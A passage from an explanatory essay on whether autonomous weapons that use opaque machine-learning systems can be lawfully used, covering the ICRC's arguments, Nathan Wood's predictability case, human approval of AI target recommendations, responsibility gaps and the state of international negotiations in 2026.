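The objective is the hardest part to transfer from a contest to a war. Lockheed trained one of its shooting policies with a weight of 3 on the reward for having the opponent in its sights and −3 on the penalty for being in the opponent's sights. Those weights are sensible for a contest, but in a war a commander may decide that they would rather let an enemy escape than lose a pilot, or may accept the loss of a cheap drone to protect a city. Each of these priorities would need different weights, and nobody can look up the right ones. Sparing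 civilians or avoiding escalation would need additional reward terms, which are much harder to define than an angle and a distance.

An opponent in combat can also change the kind of fight the system faces. Banger lasted longer as soon as he changed his manoeuvres, and he had only five fights to learn in. An enemy who captured a drone could practise against its software, much as the adversarial policies were trained against KataGo.

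### What armed forces use in 2026

The best-known military uses of AI do not involve systems like AlphaGo. Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017, uses networks trained on labelled images to find objects such as vehicles in drone footage. Many drones in Ukraine use image recognition to follow a target that an operator has chosen, so they can still hit it if jamming cuts the radio link on the final approach. Language models help staff search and summarise documents. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a platform called GenAI.mil, which gives its personnel access to commercial models, beginning with Google's Gemini. Developers use reinforcement learning to train language models, but these models first learn from enormous amounts of human text, not from playing a game against themselves.

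Some weapons can attack without a person's decision even though they contain no learned policy. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, an autonomous weapon system in service since 1980, can detect, track and shoot at incoming missiles using criteria that engineers wrote, so people can state its rules. Evidence that a weapon attacked by itself therefore does not show that it had learned how to. Opacity does not require autonomy either, since an image-recognition network that only marks vehicles for an analyst is opaque but is not a weapon.

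Reports of fully autonomous strikes in Ukraine are hard to verify. In October 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told New Scientist that its drones had found and attacked targets without human control, on a small scale. In June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence said that a Russian drone, the V2U, could search for and select targets by itself. Neither claim came from an independent source. Examining a captured drone can reveal what its software can do, but not whether a person chose the target in a particular strike. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, concluded in March 2025 that full autonomy did not yet exist on the battlefield in Ukraine.

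Even if true, the claims describe drones that recognise objects in images and give no evidence of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. There seems to be no publicly known weapon in service that chooses its manoeuvres or targets with such a policy. Armed forces keep much of their software secret, so the lack of public examples is only weak evidence that no such weapon exists.

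## Whether weapons law and policy require explanation

No treaty in force makes explanation a condition for using a weapon. Some lawyers and humanitarian organisations nevertheless argue that the existing laws of war rule out a weapon if nobody can explain how it selects targets. Applied to deep reinforcement learning, the argument runs as follows:

1. An attacker must be able to foresee and limit the effects of an attack.
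2. Nobody can foresee the effects of an autonomous weapon without understanding how it selects targets.
3. Nobody understands how systems trained by deep reinforcement learning reach their decisions.
4. Armed forces therefore may not use such systems to select targets.

The conclusion mainly concerns future weapons, since no weapon publicly known to be in service selects targets with a policy trained by deep reinforcement learning. The same reasoning would apply to image-recognition networks that selected targets without human intervention, because they are also opaque.

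### What an attacker has to foresee

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war. Its principle of distinction allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The duty of precaution requires attackers to do everything feasible to check the target, spare civilians and call off an attack that turns out to be unlawful. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons under its own policy.

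These duties are harder to fulfil with an autonomous weapon, because its user doesn't know which object will trigger a strike, or exactly when and where. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes this body of law, has made a detailed legal case for new limits. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025) says that commanders must judge, when they activate the weapon, every strike it might make throughout the area and period of its operation. A weapon that recognises a type of enemy submarine is unlikely to hit a merchant ship, but one that looks for utility trucks taken over by enemy soldiers may well hit a similar truck carrying fleeing civilians.

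Few people dispute that attackers must be able to foresee their weapons' effects, though lawyers disagree about details, such as when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. The law doesn't require certainty, and the ICRC asks only that users can predict a weapon's effects "with a reasonable degree of certainty".

A commander can sometimes achieve this without knowing anything about the network. Suppose a weapon wrongly selects one civilian truck in 1,000. On a remote road where five civilian trucks pass, the chance that it selects at least one is about 0.5 per cent. If the commander leaves it active near a city until 2,000 civilian trucks have passed, the chance is about 86 per cent (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰). The commander can therefore limit the danger by choosing where and for how long to use the weapon. This calculation assumes that the error rate is the same on the remote road, near the city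 and in the tests that measured it.

### Does foresight require understanding?

In 2021 the ICRC recommended a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". In a 2025 paper, it argued that such weapons are already unlawful, because users who can't understand, predict or explain a weapon's output can't direct it at a specific military objective, and using it would be "tantamount to blind firing". It named weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples.

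The wording of the proposed ban leaves unclear whether a weapon with predictable effects must also be explainable. The 2021 version concerned a weapon's effects, while the version that the ICRC (2026) published in March also covers its functioning. If a weapon has struck only the right targets in every realistic test, its effects seem predictable, even if nobody can say how it recognises those targets. Such a weapon would be illegal if the ban requires weapons to be understood, predictable and explained, but it may be legal if predictable effects are enough. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, told Defense One (2021) to expect a debate about what counts as an "unpredictable autonomous weapon".

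Understanding how a weapon works is not enough to foresee its effects. A landmine is easy to explain, since it explodes when something presses on it, but the soldier who lays it cannot know who will step on it. The ICRC regards mines as rudimentary autonomous weapons, and most states have banned those designed to be set off by a person. The ICRC also wants to ban all autonomous weapons that target people, however well their users understand them. One reason is that a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one preparing to fire, and sensors may not capture the context that distinguishes them.

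The argument, however, depends on whether users must understand a weapon to foresee what it will do. The ICRC says that users must know how the sensors work, what could go wrong in the circumstances, and what the weapon's target profile is, meaning the set of characteristics that trigger a strike. For a missile that homes in on radar stations, engineers write down the relevant radio signals. A network's target profile is whatever pattern in its input makes its output high enough to trigger a strike, and nobody can state that pattern in full. Knowing the target profile is therefore the hardest of these requirements to meet for a trained network.

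Another part of the ICRC's case applies only to weapons that keep learning after activation, whose behaviour may change during the attack. Armed forces can avoid this by fixing the network's weights before activation, as DeepMind did for AlphaGo's matches. A fixed network can still surprise its users, but only because it receives an input they did not anticipate.

### Wood's case for predictability

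The philosopher Nathan Wood accepts that soldiers need to foresee what a weapon will do, but doubts that explanations help them much. In *Explainable AI in the military domain*, Wood (2024) points out that many autonomous weapons contain no AI. Soldiers learn in training when such a weapon works and when it doesn't, and they can use it responsibly without knowing why.

For more complicated systems, Wood asks who would use the explanation. If a weapon operates without human oversight, nobody reads an explanation during the mission. Explanations prepared in advance would have to cover every angle of approach, temperature and kind of light, so they would be either too long or incomplete. If a person supervises the weapon, a short explanation may omit the factor the system got wrong, while a full one takes too long to read in combat. Wood also fears that officials will treat explainability as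 a formality and let people with only general training operate systems they barely know.

Wood would rather rely on practised teamwork, and compares an opaque system to a combat dog. A handler who has trained with a dog for years knows when it will obey and when it may not, even though he can't read its mind. An animal psychologist might be better at explaining how dogs behave but worse at predicting what that dog will do. Wood and his wife can tell apart at least six kinds of sniffing by their own dog, but a stranger couldn't, even if Wood described them all.

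Wood uses Iran Air Flight 655 as an example of what happens without good teamwork. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes mistook the airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. He argues that better communication would have prevented this, but that explaining the ship's combat system would not have. The case also counts against his claim that the opaque agents in the American air-combat trials are unlikely to make serious targeting mistakes, because fighter pilots may also encounter an airliner.

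The comparison with dogs is good evidence that people can predict something they can't explain, but it works less well for a weapon facing an enemy. A handler learns mostly from ordinary situations, and an enemy tries to create unusual ones. KataGo's users had years of experience with it and did not know that a ring of stones would defeat it. Dogs also differ from one another, whereas a thousand drones with the same network share all its flaws, so an enemy who finds one flaw can use it against them all. A software update may also make a handler's experience out of date overnight. However, engineers can test a copy of the network in millions of simulated situations, which would be impossible with a dog.

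Wood concedes that explanations are valuable to those who design a system or investigate its mistakes. This concession matters for the legal argument because a weapons review takes place before deployment, and the reviewer relies on what designers and testers can tell her. The ICRC argues that she can anticipate how a weapon will behave only if the weapon is explainable. Even if Wood is right that soldiers can do without explanations, the state that issues the weapon may still need them.

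### Can test results stand in for an explanation?

William Boothby, a retired legal officer of the Royal Air Force, asks in the Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) whether good test results can justify using a system that may be reaching the right answers for the wrong reasons, and may later apply the same logic with disastrous consequences.

In a hypothetical case, every enemy rocket launcher in the tests is under camouflage netting, and no civilian vehicle is. A network that responds to netting would get a perfect score, then select a farmer's truck parked under a shade net as a target. More tests of the same kind would never reveal this fault, just as more training levels could not reveal the CoinRun network's goal. If researchers found a feature inside the network that responded to netting and raised the target score, this partial explanation would give the testers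 a reason to try a civilian truck under a net, and that test would confirm the fault.

It is reasonable to rely on an unexplained drug when circumstances are stable and there is no adversary, but these conditions are unlikely to hold in war. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals, deception and unforeseen interactions with other weapons among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in combat than in peacetime. The Geopolitical Hub's *Black Box paradox* warns that systems that behave predictably in simulations often produce unexpected results in the field.

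Others reply that the law has never required more than known performance. *Measure what the machine does, not what it means*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a naval officer who authorises the launch of a Tomahawk cruise missile. She is expected to understand the missile's performance, failure modes and rules for use, but not its guidance algorithm. The essay calls for hundreds of demanding tests with published error rates to make AI "statistically legible".

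The ICRC's example of guided bombs shows that foreseeing how a weapon might fail may depend on knowing roughly how it works. An officer who knows that a bomb follows a laser can foresee that smoke may block it. If she knows that it follows satellite signals, she can foresee that an enemy may send false ones. A rough idea of how the bomb finds its target lets her anticipate failures that no test has covered, even if she does not know the algorithm. For a network that has learned to recognise targets, nobody can say in advance what would disrupt it as smoke disrupts a laser, so testers and the enemy both have to discover such things one at a time.

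People can sometimes foresee what a weapon will do without understanding how it decides. A warship could let an opaque network decide which incoming missile to shoot first, while a hand-written rule blocks fire at anything flying slower than twice the speed of an airliner. The crew could not explain the network's order of fire, but they could foresee that it would not shoot down an airliner. However, the rule would also let slower missiles through. For a weapon that searches for days among civilian vehicles, no simple rule separates lawful targets from unlawful ones, and the claim that foresight requires understanding is much more convincing. The ICRC's proposed ban on unexplained weapons could cover both weapons, so it may go further than existing law. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires, which is one reason it wants a new treaty.

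Boothby expects states to treat trustworthiness as a matter of degree and to require more of it where mistakes would be worse. On a scale from zero to ten, a decision to use nuclear weapons might need a ten. The warship and the roaming weapon could then have different thresholds. But he also wants testers to have a complete list of the factors that can make a system go wrong, and nobody could know that the list was complete for a network they did not understand. His scale therefore requires a way of measuring trustworthiness that does not yet exist for these networks.

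The premise that nobody understands such systems is also true only to a degree. Researchers know far more about the Sokoban network than about KataGo. A reviewer may also need to understand only the part of a network that distinguishes military vehicles from civilian ones, but no published work has yet provided even this partial understanding of a deep reinforcement learning system in a setting as varied as a battlefield.

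### Human approval of opaque recommendations

The argument concerns only systems that select targets by themselves. The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon excludes a learned policy that flies an aircraft while a person chooses the target, and it also excludes a program that recommends targets for a person to approve. Governments often present human approval as the solution.

Maoz (2026), a cognitive neuroscientist, calls this solution an illusion in *Perché pensare che gli esseri umani possano intervenire in una guerra*, the Italian version of an essay MIT Technology Review published in April. He describes an "intention gap" between what an AI system calculates and what its human overseer can understand before a strike. If the overseer can't see why the system chose a target, her approval may add little. Maoz calls for more research on the inner workings of such systems.

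The value of having a person approve targets depends largely on what that person knows besides the system's recommendation. Suppose a system recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong. One approver sees only a label and a confidence score, while another also has live video and separate records of the place.

| Approver's information | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
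|---|---|---|---|
| Label and score only | 931 of 950 | 40 of 50 | 4.1% |
| Video and separate records as well | 931 of 950 | 10 of 50 | 1.1% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, neither approver sees the network's reasons, yet the second prevents four times as many wrong strikes as the first. Independent evidence can therefore make approval meaningful even if the system stays opaque. But at two minutes per target, one person would need more than 33 hours to check all 1,000.

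Military writers disagree about whether people will get that time. A 2026 article in the US Army War College's *War Room* predicts that people overwhelmed by fast systems will approve decisions in bundles or defer too much to the AI, which would at best maintain "an illusion of human control". The Modern War Institute's *Designing Lethal Decisions* rejects the rule that higher stakes make human approval more essential, because people in a crisis have to decide quickly on incomplete information and are therefore less likely to catch an error.

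The Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) defends existing practice. It argues that human judgement remained central to targeting in Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, and that AI did not remove people from the process, as some believe. The use of human judgement does not show how often people caught the system's mistakes. Measuring that would require records of the recommendations they rejected and those they should have rejected.

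Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* places automatic target recognition in a long history of moving work from operators to machines. The Norden bombsight of the Second World War calculated when to release a bomb, and later kits steered bombs to coordinates that a person had entered. This history shows that armed forces can use machines without doing the calculations themselves. But a person still chose the target for those bombs, whereas with automatic target recognition a person specifies a type of target and an area, and the machine identifies which objects fit.

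*Measure what the machine does, not what it means* replies to Maoz using the example of a strike on a school in the Iranian town of Minab, which it says killed more than a hundred children. According to the essay, a preliminary American investigation blamed outdated intelligence that did not show the building was a school, and analysts, lawyers and commanders had all approved the target. The essay assumes that an AI model helped select the school, but the evidence it cites shows only that American forces used AI to process intelligence during the campaign. If its account of the investigation is right, the error could have occurred without AI. Inspecting a network would not have revealed the error, but checking the age of the records might have.

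### Responsibility for a strike nobody can explain

Suppose an autonomous weapon destroys a bus full of civilians, and investigators can't find out why it selected the bus. In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that it would be unfair to blame anyone in such a case, a problem writers call a responsibility gap. The programmers may have warned that the system could behave unpredictably, the commander could not control its choice, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.

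The accountability gap is narrower for governments than for individuals. A state answers for unlawful acts by its armed forces and may owe compensation, whoever is personally to blame. To convict a person of a war crime, prosecutors generally have to show that she meant to hit civilians or, in some courts, that she knowingly took an unjustified risk. Either is hard to prove when no one can explain why the weapon failed.

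Wood thinks it reasonable to hold the handler responsible, as with a dog, though he notes that the law on animals in combat has a gap of its own. Holding the handler responsible is fair if she ignored a known danger. But if the weapon failed in a way that no test or experience had suggested, she would be blamed for something she could not have foreseen.

One reply is that everyone who deploys an opaque network knows it may have undiscovered flaws, so they can't claim to be completely surprised when one appears. *Measure what the machine does, not what it means* holds that people are accountable for the decision to deploy. But several people share this decision. Boothby points out that commanders are entitled to assume that the weapons their state issues are lawful within the stated limits. The reviewer who set those limits relied on testers, and the testers relied on the developer. Each of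 them may have acted reasonably. A state could reduce the problem by naming, before deployment, one official who accepts the remaining risk and answers for it.

Investigators may also be able to explain part of an "unexplained" failure. If the weapon recorded its sensor data, they can feed the same data to a copy of the network on the same type of hardware and see whether it selects the bus again. They can then alter the image, perhaps by removing a roof rack, until the selection changes. This would not reveal the network's whole procedure, but it could show whether the failure came from the network, a faulty sensor or an instruction to search the wrong area. An attack drone that explodes on its target destroys any records it has not transmitted, so in practice missing records may be a greater obstacle than the network's opacity.

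Boothby also argues that people can usually identify a human mistake and learn from it, but may not find out what went wrong with an AI system in time, or at all. In the meantime, every other weapon with the same network may repeat the mistake.

### What governments have agreed

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and realistic tests of whether a weapon works as expected against adversaries who adapt. According to Wood, the 2023 version also names explainability as a factor in developing and using these weapons. The directive doesn't ban opaque systems, and the Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress.

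*The Black Box, Unlocked* (Holland Michel, 2020), published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, examined what it means for a military AI system to be predictable and understandable, and how much of each a given use requires. Holland Michel gives the example of a drone mapping unknown tunnels. Even if the drone is technically reliable, its operators can't know what it will do, because they don't know what it will find. Wood replies that the same is true of a soldier sent into the tunnels, and that what matters is whether people can predict the response to a given situation. When UNIDIR published the study, it noted in *Mystery Machines* (2020) that the terms were still ambiguous. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still listed the "black box" nature of AI among the technological risks.

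A dispute in 2026 between the Pentagon and Anthropic was partly about who decides when a system is ready. The Innovator's *Focus On AI* reports that Anthropic wanted guardrails against using Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans, while the Pentagon insisted on being able to use it for "all lawful purposes". *There is no battlefield exception to human-centered AI* (Gupta, 2026) states that Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks. The dispute concerned a language model, not a system like AlphaGo, but limiting use to "lawful purposes" settles little while states disagree about what the law requires of an opaque weapon.

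Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The convention's review conference in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 without a decision to negotiate a binding treaty. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that a group of government experts now has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (Anews, 2026) reports that the group had already agreed on elements of a possible instrument.

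Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention decides by consensus, so any one of its 128 member states can block a proposal. The ICRC regretted the outcome and again urged a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons. It pointed out that 163 states in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee had backed a call for negotiations a month earlier. Until states agree on such a rule and on what "unpredictable" means, each decides in its own weapons reviews how much explanation to demand.
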